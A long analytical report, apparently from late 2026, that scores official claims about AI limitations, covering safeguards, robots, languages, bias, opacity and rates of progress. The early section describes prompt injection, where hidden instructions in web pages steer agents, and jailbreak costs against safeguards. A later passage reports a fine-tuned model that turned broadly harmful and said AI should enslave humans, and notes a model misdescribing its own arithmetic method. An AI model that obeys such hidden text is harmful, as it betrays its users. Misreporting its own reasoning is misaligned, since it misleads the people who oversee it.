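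Developers also doubt their own safeguards. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Anthropic had made one of the two models that withstood FAR.AI's tests, so its decision suggests that even relatively strong safeguards may not be enough for the next generation of models.

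### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent can receive a harmful instruction even when its user is honest. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent will read, such as a website or a database. The model receives both the user's request and this material as text in its context window, and it may follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to prevent because neither the user nor the developer controls the outside material.

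The 2026 international report reproduces developers' figures on how often hidden instructions succeeded against major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The success rate fell over that period but remained relatively high. These figures allow the attacker ten attempts, so they are higher than single-attempt rates would be. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the rate within ten attempts would be about 40%. Counting ten attempts is still reasonable, because a real attacker can try more than once.

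Hidden instructions also differ from jailbreaks in scale. A person who jailbreaks a chatbot gets one harmful conversation at a time, whereas hidden instructions on a single web page can affect every agent that visits it. If 100,000 agents read the page and 1% act on the hidden text, the attacker has 1,000 victims. A failure rate that would be acceptable for most other limitations in this record could therefore be dangerous here.

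Developers can reduce the damage by restricting what an agent can do or requiring a person to approve important actions. Neither makes the model better at ignoring hidden text. An agent that can't send email or make payments is also less useful, and Bengio and colleagues warn that people who supervise AI tend to trust it too much.

### The verdicts

| Claim | As worded | Underlying problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
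| Inconsistency (Bengio) | Persisted | Persisted |
| Weak safeguards (Bengio) | Persisted | Narrowed |

The first verdict on inconsistency means very little, because a claim of "not always" is so easy to satisfy. The underlying problem is that people can't count on the same result when they repeat or rephrase a request. That problem **persisted**. Rabanser and colleagues found little improvement in repeated runs and only modest improvement with rewording. They report no halving of either kind of failure, so there is no error-halving time.

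This verdict is fairly uncertain. Bengio criticized models that contradict themselves, which isn't quite the same as agents whose results vary. However, Narayanan advised on the interim report, which suggests that its contributors might have accepted the test. The verdict would change to "narrowed" if the share of tasks with mixed results had halved since 2024 and the share that agents always fail had not risen.

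The claim about safeguards **persisted** as worded. Experts defeated every system that the UK AI Security Institute tested, and the safeguards of two of the four leading models in FAR.AI's comparison could be broken for less than the price of a cheap phone. The underlying problem, that a determined person can get dangerous help with time or money they can spare, has **narrowed**. Breaking the best-defended models now takes hours of expert work or thousands of dollars, whereas ten minutes used to be enough. We can't give an error-halving time for this problem either, because the institute's experts succeeded both times and only the effort changed.

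"Narrowed" may be too generous, because the scoring rules are based on the best leading models. That makes sense for most limitations, since users who want accurate answers can choose the most accurate model, but an attacker will choose the least protected one. Based on the $58 figure for Grok 4.5, the underlying problem would be scored "persisted". It would be scored "overcome" only if every leading model withstood attacks by well-funded, independent expert teams using both direct requests and hidden instructions.

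## Scoring the claims about robots, languages, bias and opacity

Better reasoning alone wouldn't remove any of the remaining limitations. A robot needs practice with physical objects, and a model can describe what Ethiopians eat for breakfast only if somebody wrote it down. People have to agree on what counts as fair before anyone can say whether a model is biased. Models are opaque partly because researchers don't fully understand how they work.

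### Turning a sentence into a movement

Official assessments in 2023 and 2024 already differed on how well AI could control robots. A UK government paper listed directing robots, including "movement control", among the things AI could do with varying success. Bengio, who had reviewed the paper, wrote seven months later that models "cannot yet effectively control physical robots or machines". The two statements are fairly easy to reconcile, because models could already choose a robot's next step, such as picking up a sponge, while other software moved the arm. The models were bad at producing the movements themselves.

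A *vision-language-action model* does both jobs. RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the apple in the bowl", and produces a row of whole numbers the way a chatbot produces words. Three numbers set how far the gripper moves in each direction, three set how far it rotates, one sets how far it opens, and one marks whether the task is finished. The robot moves slightly, the camera takes a new picture, and the model produces the next row. Because RT-2 had also trained on text and images from the web, it could sometimes handle objects that were not in its robot training data. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor.

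The main obstacle is a lack of data. The web already held large amounts of text for training language models, but there are hardly any recordings of how people's fingers move during tasks such as washing up. Researchers usually have to steer a robot through a task by hand, in real time, many times over. Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its 2024 model π0 on about 10,000 hours of robot data, which was a lot for the field. By comparison, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 150 million hours to read the three trillion tokens in the largest text collections of 2023. Recordings from one robot are also less useful for another with different arms. Simulated practice is cheaper, but towels and wet plates are hard to simulate accurately.

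### Homes and warehouses

According to Bengio and colleagues, by February 2026 the best of these models could take an instruction like "clean the kitchen" and carry out a series of steps in an unfamiliar, controlled setting. They still struggled with oddly shaped objects and unexpected events, and housework remained on the list of things AI could not do.

In November 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that π*0.6, a model that also learns from its own attempts, had made espresso for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. On some of the hardest tasks, the extra practice roughly halved the failure rate. But the company chose these tasks itself. In the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, where the organisers set 50 household tasks in simulated homes, the winning system scored 26%, even with credit for partly finished work.

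Warehouses are easier because the owner controls the shelves, the lighting and most of the objects. Agility Robotics announced in November 2025 that its humanoid robot Digit had moved more than 100,000 plastic crates at a commercial site. Amazon's Vulcan, a robot arm with a sense of touch, could handle about three-quarters of the types of item in stock and signalled for a person's help with the rest. Neither result is strong evidence about general-purpose models, because software built for one job can also move crates.

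The claim that models cannot effectively control robots is **overcome** as worded, because one well-documented success is enough to refute "cannot". A reader who takes "effectively" to mean as reliably as a household appliance would score it "narrowed". The underlying problem, that robots can't do ordinary chores in an ordinary home, has **narrowed**, though confidence in this verdict is low. Failures seem to have shifted from basic control to awkward objects and unexpected events, but a score of 26% would also fit "persisted". The evidence dates from February 2026 or earlier, so robots may have improved since then and the verdict may be out of date.

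### Where 79% and 12% come from

Bengio's interim report said that models "struggle to adapt to cultures that are less represented" in their training data. Pre-training adjusts the weights slightly for each word, so a language with few pages online contributes few adjustments. Much everyday knowledge is never written down, and digitised books leave out oral traditions. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov and colleagues, 2023) also found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. The extra tokens make the text more expensive to process and fill the context window sooner.

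The 2026 international report illustrates the gap with a study in which models answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture correctly but only 12% of those about Ethiopian culture. The figures match those in *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024). *BLEnD* asked people in 16 countries and regions the same 500 questions, such as what street food people like to eat, and usually collected answers from five people for each question. A model's answer counted as correct if any of those people had given it.

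The 12% is an average over 16 models, some of them much weaker than GPT-4, the best model in the study. GPT-4's widest gap between any two cultures was 57 points, compared with 67 points between the American and Ethiopian averages. The American questions were also in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so the low score reflects both poor knowledge of the culture and poor command of the language. For cultures whose languages are little used online, models generally did better when the questions were in English.

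*Afri-MCQA* (2026) shows that an average over models can mislead. In one of its tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 79% of the Amharic questions correctly, while Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 3% correctly. Their average would be 41%, which is far from both scores.

*BLEnD* found some patterns in the mistakes. GPT-4 kept answering "seblak", a famous local dish, when asked about food in West Java. It also gave South Korean answers to questions about North Korea and named an Azerbaijani basketball star who doesn't exist.

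### Did the gap shrink, or did both ends rise?

The interim report's contributors would probably have accepted *BLEnD* as a test, since one of its creators, Alice Oh, was a senior adviser to the report. However, its original questions are no longer reliable. In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) saw some systems get perfect scores on the old Chinese questions and nearly perfect ones on the Amharic questions, and suspected that newer models had trained on them. They therefore based their main results on answers they had gathered for 17 more combinations of language and culture. GPT-4.1 got 85% of the short-answer questions right for Singapore in English, but only 41% for Ireland in Irish and 31% for Morocco in Arabic. The top-ranked team used the newer GPT-5.2 with a search system for cultural facts and averaged 59.5%, the same as GPT-4.1.

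To be marked correct, an answer had to match a local person's wording almost exactly. When one team had people re-mark its Persian answers, the score rose by 18 points. The format mattered even more, as GPT-4.1 scored 85% on Morocco when it could choose from four options in English.

*Macaron* (2026) allows a comparison over time, because it tested models of different ages on the same questions in local languages.

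| Language | GPT-4o mini (July 2024) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) | Gemini 3 Flash Preview (December 2025) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hindi | 81.5% | 85.5% | 96.5% |
| Tagalog | 70.2% | 69.7% | 84.8% |
| Tunisian Arabic | 62.5% | 57.0% | 82.0% |
| Yoruba | 60.5% | 61.8% | 83.2% |

Scores in both Hindi and Yoruba rose between the first model, GPT-4o mini, and the last, Gemini. The gap between the two languages shrank from 21 points to 13, but the ratio of their failure rates grew. GPT-4o mini failed roughly twice as often in Yoruba as in Hindi, and Gemini failed almost five times as often. Failures halved about every seven months in Hindi and about every 14 months in Yoruba. The Claude model, only two months older than the Gemini one, had hardly improved on GPT-4o mini outside Hindi, so a newer model isn't necessarily much better.

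Missing facts explain only part of the difference. In *AfrIFact* (2026), GPT-5.2 checked claims from cultural news. Given the relevant evidence, it was right about 98% of the time in English and 82% on average in ten African languages. Without the evidence, the African average was 80%, so supplying the facts barely helped in those languages. It also did worse in Swahili (71%) than in Amharic (90%), although Swahili is one of the most widely spoken languages in Africa.

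As worded, the claim about less-represented cultures has **narrowed**, since failures in Yoruba and Tunisian Arabic more than halved. This score is generous to the claim, because GPT-4o mini was a cheap model and the leading models of 2024 presumably did better. The underlying problem is that people get worse answers if the training data contains little about them or in their language. That problem **persisted**, because the gap in points fell by less than half and the ratio of failures grew.

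### Passing a bias test

NSCAI said that machine learning amplified the biases in its data, the House of Lords committee said that language models exhibited bias, and Bengio said that bias "remains unsolved". Deleting race and gender from the data doesn't solve the problem because, as the UK government explained, models can infer both from names, locations and other details. Training on human feedback can also introduce the biases of the people who give it. The 2026 international report narrowed its scope and left bias out, so the omission isn't evidence of progress.

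One of the most common tests is BBQ, which Alicia Parrish and colleagues published in 2021. In one question, a grandfather and his grandson are trying to book a taxi by phone, and the model has to identify which of them is uncomfortable using the phone. The text doesn't include enough information to tell, so the right answer is that it's unknown. Another version adds the missing information, sometimes contradicting the stereotype, to check whether the model uses it.

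In OpenAI's system card for o1 (2024), o1-preview did better than the older GPT-4o on one part of a test and worse on another. When the text contained the answer, o1-preview was right 94% of the time and GPT-4o 72%. When it didn't, o1-preview correctly declined to pick anyone 63% of the time and GPT-4o 97%. An official could have reported either improvement or decline by citing only one of these results.

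There is also a mathematical difficulty. Suppose that 50 of 100 applicants from one group are qualified for a job, and 20 of 100 from another. A screening program recommends 80% of the qualified applicants and 20% of the unqualified ones in each group, which seems fair.

| Group | Qualified and recommended | Unqualified and recommended | Recommendations that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40 | 10 | 80% |
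| Second | 16 | 16 | 50% |

An employer would soon learn to distrust the program's recommendations for the second group. Making the recommendations equally trustworthy would require different error rates for the two groups. As long as the groups differ and the program makes mistakes, it can't satisfy both standards of fairness.

More realistic tests have also found bias in opposite directions. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave models the same content in standard English and in African American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs, although they described African Americans favourably when asked about them directly. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) instead changed the names on job applications.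 The models looked fair in simple prompts, but when the researchers added ordinary details, such as a company description and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Both results are discrimination, and a test that covered only names would have missed the prejudice against a dialect.

The claim that bias is unsolved **persisted** as worded. The underlying problem, that models treat people differently because of who they are, is **unscorable** because no realistic test covers leading models from both 2024 and late 2026. Researchers could easily create one by giving both generations the same job and loan applications, varying only the names and dialects, and comparing the decisions.

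### Looking inside the model

In 2023 the UK government wrote that researchers had explained only "a small fraction of behaviours in toy models". Developers could observe what their models did but understood little about why. Bengio called the models' workings "inscrutable, including to the model developers".

A model's *neurons* are the simple calculating units in its network, and each produces a number. For years most researchers thought that individual neurons were a poor place to look for meaning, because one neuron might respond to several unrelated concepts. A model seemed to have more concepts than neurons and to store each concept as a pattern across many of them. Researchers therefore trained a second network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to separate the patterns. If x is the list of neuron outputs at some point in the model, the second network approximates it as

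x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The training penalises both inaccuracy and large values of f, so only a few features are active at once. A person can look at the texts that activate each feature.

In May 2024, the same month as the interim report, Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* described millions of such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One represented the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude claimed to be the bridge. Ten months later, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025) traced how features affect one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas before reaching Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California,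 it answered Sacramento. The model also said it had added two numbers by carrying the one, but the researchers found that it had used a different method. Their methods gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Two results from late 2026 suggest that neurons mixed unrelated concepts less than researchers had thought. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimates in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, if positive and negative outputs are treated separately. For example, a neuron might respond to legal terms with positive outputs and to cooking with negative ones, and would seem to mix unrelated concepts if the two were counted together. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) separately reports that a neuron rarely contributes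 two unrelated concepts at once. This claim is weaker because a neuron could still do different jobs in different texts.

If these findings hold for leading models, researchers could study the neurons directly and avoid the errors that a second network introduces. But labelling individual neurons isn't enough to predict what a model will do. If a behaviour depended on 20 neurons chosen at random, and 90% of all neurons were understandable, the chance that all 20 were understandable would be only 12%. Researchers would also have to work out how the neurons interact.

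Bengio had proposed a more practical standard, that an interpretation should be useful for some other task, and noted that simpler techniques often worked just as well. There has been some progress by that standard. Karvonen and Marks found the directions that represented race and gender in their models, and removing those directions reduced the differences in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points. Instructing the models not to discriminate had been much less reliable.

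Prediction has improved less. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, sometimes saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers found this by accident. OpenAI later found a feature, which it associated with a "toxic persona", that helped explain the change, but only after others had reported the behaviour.

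The UK government's remark about toy models is out of date, but it comes from the paper's chapter on risks and doesn't count towards the totals. Opacity **persisted** as worded. If researchers could explain practically nothing in commercial models in 2023 and about a quarter of selected prompts in 2025, the failure rate fell from about 100% to 75%, well short of halving. The neuron findings might justify "narrowed", but neither includes a comparable figure for whole behaviours. The underlying problem, that developers can't tell from a model's internals what it will do in a new situation, also **persisted**. It would count as narrowed if researchers examined new models before release, listed the unwanted behaviours they expected, and were later found to have caught most of those that occurred.

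## Which kinds of limitation eroded fastest

The official assessments named 22 separate limitations between 2018 and 2024. By December 2026, six of the statements were no longer true as worded, but none of the underlying problems had gone away completely.

| Claim | First stated | As worded | Underlying problem | Error-halving time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length of context | 2023 | Overcome | Narrowed | About 7 months |
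| Common sense | 2018 | Overcome | Narrowed | About 16 months |
| Mathematical discovery | 2021 | Overcome | Narrowed | None |
| Cyberattacks | 2024 | Overcome | Narrowed | None |
| Robots | 2024 | Overcome | Narrowed | None |
| New ideas | 2024 | Overcome ("not capable"); persisted ("appears to be limited") | Unscorable | None |
| False statements | 2023 | Narrowed | Narrowed | About 7 months, from late 2025 |
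| Multi-step work | 2023 | Narrowed | Narrowed | 9 to 13 months |
| Planning | 2023 | Narrowed | Narrowed | 17 to 18 months |
| Generalisation | 2021 | Narrowed | Narrowed | None |
| Local knowledge | 2023 | Narrowed | Unscorable | None |
| Less-represented cultures | 2024 | Narrowed | Persisted | About 14 months (Yoruba) |
| Compositional reasoning | 2024 | Persisted | Narrowed | None |
| Human-level reasoning | 2024 | Persisted | Narrowed | None |
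| Weak safeguards | 2024 | Persisted | Narrowed | None |
| Bias | 2021 | Persisted | Unscorable | None |
| Inconsistency | 2024 | Persisted | Persisted | None |
| Opacity | 2018 | Persisted | Persisted | None |
| Causality | 2021 | Unscorable | Unscorable | None |
| Social norms | 2021 | Unscorable | Unscorable | None |
| Human-level ability | 2021 | Unscorable | Unscorable | None |
| Data leaks | 2024 | Unscorable | Unscorable | None |

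The Lords committee's complaint about data leaks cannot be scored because nobody seems to have published results from the same test for leading models from both 2024 and 2026.

The error-halving times come from different tests over different years, so differences of a month or two between them aren't meaningful. Errors fell fastest on MATH, where they halved every five months. The table has no row for MATH because no official had said that models couldn't do exam problems.

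### Sorting the claims by feature

Five features might explain the differences in speed. Some claims have more than one of them, and eight have none.

| Feature | Claims | Underlying problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A program can check new work | Length of context, multi-step work, planning, mathematical discovery, compositional reasoning, cyberattacks, inconsistency | 6 narrowed, 1 persisted |
| More computing or longer windows help | The first six above, plus common sense, false statements and generalisation | 9 narrowed |
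| Users need near-perfect performance | False statements, inconsistency, weak safeguards, robots | 3 narrowed, 1 persisted |
| Progress needs private, physical or scarce data | Local knowledge, robots, less-represented cultures | 1 narrowed, 1 persisted, 1 unscorable |
| An adversary is involved | Weak safeguards, cyberattacks | 2 narrowed |

Whether a problem can be checked automatically explains surprisingly little about whether it narrowed. Six of the seven checkable problems narrowed, but so did six of the eight others that have a verdict. Inconsistency is the checkable problem that persisted, even though a program can easily run a task five times and compare the results. The clearest difference is that every checkable problem has a verdict, while seven of the other 15 are unscorable. We learn little about AI from this, since a problem that nobody can check is also hard to score.

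Computing power has the strongest result, with all nine problems in its row narrowing, compared with three of the six others that have a verdict. If the three "persisted" verdicts had fallen at random among the 15 scorable problems, the chance of all three falling outside that row would be about one in 23. But the reasoning is partly circular, because the usual evidence that computing power helps with a problem is that the problem shrank as developers used more of it. The result also depends on leaving inconsistency out of the row, though developers could use more computing power to reduce it somewhat, by running a task several times and taking the majority answer. Moving inconsistency into the row raises the probability of getting so good a result by chance to about one in four.

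### Wei's argument about verification

The AI researcher Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, gives a reason to expect checkable tasks to fall first. Reinforcement learning works by rewarding good attempts, so the training software needs a way of recognising them. Wei argues that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily someone can verify the result. The best tasks meet five conditions:

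- Everyone agrees on what a good answer is.
- Checking an answer takes seconds.
- A computer can check many answers at once.
- The result of the check closely matches the real quality of the answer.
- The check can rank answers, and not just pass or fail them.

Finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 equal smaller hexagons meets all five criteria. Google's AlphaEvolve system has made progress on problems like it by proposing answers, scoring them and trying again. By contrast, a diet of only bison and broccoli is easy to propose, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Tasks can also be made easier to verify. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a good set of test cases does much the same for a program.

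The mechanism is plausible, but Wei's evidence for it is weak. He points out that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them so far. But he also says that hard-to-verify benchmarks struggle to become popular, so there are hardly any to compare the solved ones with.

### Work that people have to judge

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) supply part of the missing comparison in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They had 41 models attempt, in text, more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations. People with experience of the job rated the results from 1 to 9, with 7 or more meaning that a manager would accept the work without edits. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Failures halved every 2.2 to 2.8 years,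 much more slowly than in any row of the combined table.

That contrast is partly an artefact of the measure. Suppose that the odds of success, meaning the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, grow by a constant factor g each year. If the current success rate is s, failures halve in roughly

ln 2 ÷ (s × ln g) years

With the same g, halving the failure rate therefore takes nine times as long at 10% success as at 90%. For example, models completed fewer than 5% of the UK AI Security Institute's hour-long software tasks in late 2023 and more than 40% by mid-2025. The failure rate fell only from about 95% to 60%, a pace at which it would take well over two years to halve, but the odds of success grew about fivefold a year.

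Growth in the odds is a fairer way of comparing tests that started from different levels.

| Test | Success rate, start and end | Months | Yearly growth in the odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 42.5% to 95% | 18 | 8.7 times |
| METR's one-hour tasks | 8% to 91% | 31 | 6.3 times |
| UK AI Security Institute's hour-long software tasks | 5% to 40% | About 19 | 5 times |
| Avoiding false answers on AA-Omniscience | 60% to 88% | 12 | 4.9 times |
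| Large planning tasks | 6% to 68% | 28 | At least 4.7 times |
| Everyday culture in Yoruba | 60.5% to 83.2% | 17 | 2.3 times |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79% to 95% | 34 | 1.8 times |
| Work tasks rated by workers | 60% to 70% | 15 | 1.4 times |

The software and work tasks cover overlapping periods, and the large difference between fivefold and 1.4-fold growth is the best evidence for Wei's argument. Some of that difference probably comes from the ratings, though. If reviewers rejected one acceptable answer in ten at random, even a perfect model would score 90%. Models also had to answer in at most 700 words, and the tasks excluded work that involved opening files or repeated exchanges with colleagues.

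Another result from the same study fits the argument less well. If verifiability decided which occupations AI could do, computing and mathematical jobs should rank near the top. Models succeeded at 55.6% of those tasks, compared with 63.9% of office and administrative tasks. Most of the gap is explained by task length, since the computing tasks averaged 20 hours and the office tasks three, but even allowing for this, there is no sign of an advantage for computing. Newer models also improved by similar amounts in most types of job.

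Mertens and colleagues found that larger models beat smaller ones mostly on short tasks, while newer models beat older ones by about the same margin at every task length. Increasing model size alone therefore seems a poor way to fix failures on long tasks.

### Formal plans, and other tasks that had a checker all along

Verifiability alone was not enough to make planning one of the first limitations to erode. Programs could check formal plans decades before language models could write them, and PDDL plans meet most of Wei's conditions almost perfectly, yet GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks that Corrêa and colleagues set.

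Wei can reasonably reply that his argument depends on reinforcement learning that works across many kinds of task, which developers didn't have until recently. The scores support this, since DeepSeek-R1, which was trained this way, did far better than the slightly newer GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning model. A checker is useful for training only when developers have a method that can use its results and the model succeeds often enough to be rewarded.

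Verifiability doesn't explain which plans models learned to write. The same validator checked all eight types of task. Between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number solved rose from 4 to 25 out of 45 in Floortile but only from 11 to 15 in Sokoban.

Operating a computer is another poor fit. Epoch AI notes that people complete about 73% of the tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer use, in a median time of 112 seconds. The best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. Yet models could already find a fact in a text that would take a person days to read. As one explanation, METR mentions that OSWorld's creators traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks.

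Factual questions also have answer keys, but models kept guessing for years because the usual scoring encouraged it. Training with a checker reinforces whatever behavior the checker rewards, which isn't always what users want.

### METR's comparison across domains

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. METR fitted a curve to the results where it had them for separate groups of tasks. Where it had only a total score, it assumed that success rates fell with task length as steeply as they did on its own software tasks, so those estimates are rough.

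In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every two to six months. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. Tesla's self-driving software, which METR measured differently, improved more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. Over three years, that rate multiplies performance by 3.5, while doubling every four months multiplies it by 512.

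This comparison can't show whether verifiability matters. METR acknowledges that nearly all the benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also notes that they barely cover management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the US. Self-driving is the exception, but it differs from the other domains in too many other ways to isolate the effect of verifiability. It is physical, it depends on data from real roads, and an 80% success rate would be catastrophic.

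### Reliability, physical work and adversaries

On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 50% success was about 11 times its horizon at 80%. The gap is a little over three doublings, or roughly 14 months at recent rates. Historically, the two horizons had grown at about the same rate, so models reached a given horizon later under the stricter standard, but their progress was no slower. Readers commenting on *METR Time Horizons*, a 2026 essay about the faster trend, noticed that the 50% horizon had begun to grow faster than the 80% one, though some METR staff suspected the difference was noise.

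The required success rate matters much more where progress is slow. Going from 60% to 99% success means multiplying the odds by 66. That takes a bit over two years at the rate of progress on METR's one-hour tasks, and about 12 years at the rate for work that people judge. Mertens and colleagues likewise expect near-perfect success at average-worker quality by around 2035, a date they consider optimistic because it assumes that progress doesn't slow down.

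Physical work may be the clearest barrier to training. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scores nearly 18,000 job tasks on how feasible it would be to teach them through reinforcement learning. It scores 43.9% of them at zero because they fail a test of physical feasibility, and the rest average 52. These scores estimate what developers could train models to do, not what models can already do.

There is too little evidence to say much about adversaries. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the length of hacking task that models complete 80% of the time had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, and that two later models exceeded that trend. One of them, a version of Claude Mythos Preview, finished a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in six of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. The claim that safeguards are weak is the only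 one tested with an opponent. Experts always got past the safeguards, but the best-defended models took them far longer, so the apparent progress is either none or a lot, depending on whether it is measured by the experts' success rate or by the time they needed.

### The remedies from 2023

The UK government suggested remedies for three of its limitations. Developers have tried most of them.

| Limitation | Remedy | Used by 2026? | Did it work? |
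| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| False statements | Knowledge stores | Widely, mostly as search | Partly; some chatbots with search still got voting rules wrong |
| False statements | Teaching models what they don't know | Unevenly | Yes, where developers made it a priority |
| Long tasks | Long-term memory | Yes, as notes outside the model | Helped in games; little evidence from long jobs |
| Long tasks | More data on long tasks | Probably | Impossible to separate from other training |
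| Long tasks | Better scaffolds | Yes | A large gain in 2024, much smaller since |
| Long tasks | Splitting the work into steps | Yes, including among teams of agents | Very well where a program checks the parts |
| Local knowledge | Access to private data | Yes, through search and connectors | Yes, for anything written down |
| Local knowledge | More efficient fine-tuning | Not available for GPT-6 Astra | Little evidence |

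The evidence is strongest for scaffolds. The UK AI Security Institute found that in late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on a software repair benchmark by almost 40% over a basic one, after which the gap began to close. In February, METR (2026) compared its own scaffolds, one of which simply has the agent act, see the result and repeat, with Claude Code and Codex, the programming agents that Anthropic and OpenAI sell. The commercial products did no better than METR's scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

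*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* also found little difference in success rates, which varied by no more than eight percentage points when the same model used different scaffolds. But the number of tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. The scaffold may therefore still matter a great deal to a customer who pays for the tokens, even if it no longer adds much to the model's ability.

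More data on long tasks may have mattered most, but outsiders can't tell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that developers disclose little about their training data. *METR Time Horizons* attributes much of the recent speed of progress to a rapid increase in reinforcement learning. It expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning becomes too expensive to keep scaling up at that rate. The November 2026 figures showed no sign of a slowdown.

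The British paper named no remedy for weak generalisation, but the weakness lessened anyway. The paper mentioned step-by-step thinking as a tip for writing better prompts. Developers later built reasoning models on that idea, and these models probably did more to reduce the limitations the paper listed than any of the remedies it named.

### Trying to break the ranking

The evidence suggests a rough order. AI systems improved fastest on exam mathematics, long contexts and well-specified software tasks, and almost as fast on formal planning and factual questions. They improved more slowly on less-represented languages, household robotics and work whose quality people have to judge. They hardly became more consistent or less opaque.

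Planning's rank depends heavily on which test the scorer uses. GPT-4 failed about 66% of the small Blocksworld tasks in PlanBench, and Gemini 3 Flash failed about 3% of a similar set two years later. That gives an error-halving time of about six months instead of 17 or 18, which would put planning among the limitations that eroded fastest. METR's results are also sensitive to the choice of tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that during 2025, when the longest time horizons were between one and four hours, only 14 tasks fell in that range.

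The claims also overlap. Planning, generalisation, compositional reasoning and mathematical discovery all improved when reasoning models arrived, and the first three share some test results. If they count as one claim, the chance that luck explains the success of computing power rises from one in 23 to one in 11.

Ranking the claims only as worded produces an order that mostly reflects how officials phrased them. Claims about robots and mathematical discovery tie at the top, although a robot that can reliably tidy a stranger's kitchen is still some way off. Five of the six statements that models overcame said flatly that AI couldn't do something or hadn't done it, so a single success was enough to refute them. Most of the seven that persisted set a standard close to perfection, such as text that is always consistent or safeguards that reliably hold.

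Ranking by the underlying problems alone gives a 12-way tie at "narrowed", with inconsistency, opacity and less-represented cultures last. Only inconsistency and opacity persisted on both lists, so the bottom of the ranking is more reliable than the top.

The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* listed three things that AI could not do. All three were still listed in some form in the international report of February 2026, but two were stated more weakly, which fits "narrowed" fairly well. The standard for avoiding false statements rose from "reliably" to "very high reliability", and the limitation on producing entirely novel ideas became one on solving science and mathematics problems that need novel insight.

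### What officials and forecasters tended to miss

Officials could name only limitations that someone had already noticed. For *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched nearly 250,000 research papers from 2022 to early 2025 and found 14,648 that discussed limitations of language models in some depth. A language model did most of the sorting, and it agreed with human annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Reasoning was the most studied limitation, followed by generalisation, hallucination, bias and security. All five are on the officials' list, as expected, since officials relied on this research.

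Research attention doesn't seem to explain how fast limitations eroded. Researchers wrote a great deal about security and bias, yet the claims about both persisted as worded. Long context fits the explanation better, since its share of the limitation papers at leading conferences rose from about 2% in 2022 to 10% in late 2024, while context windows were growing. But researchers may have been responding to developers' progress rather than causing it.

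The table has no row for difficulty reasoning about text and images together. The survey also found that this weakness's share of limitation preprints rose from about 2% to nearly 10%. Leading models still had trouble with spatial puzzles in 2026, so adding this weakness to the table would probably make progress look slower.

The yearly review *2025 in AI predictions* evaluates a dozen predictions about that year, nine of which overestimated AI. One forecaster thought a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge, by the end of the year, but the best score was 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025.

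Neither was wrong for long. Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% on the exam, with tools, in November 2026, and an OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem that September. The review also acknowledges a selection effect, because people who publish bold short-term forecasts tend to expect a lot from AI.

Official lists of limitations have the reverse bias. Every entry describes something AI does badly, so only improvements in AI can contradict the list. Officials also credited models with abilities, such as controlling robots, perhaps too early. Scoring those claims alongside the limitations would probably make AI's progress look less impressive.
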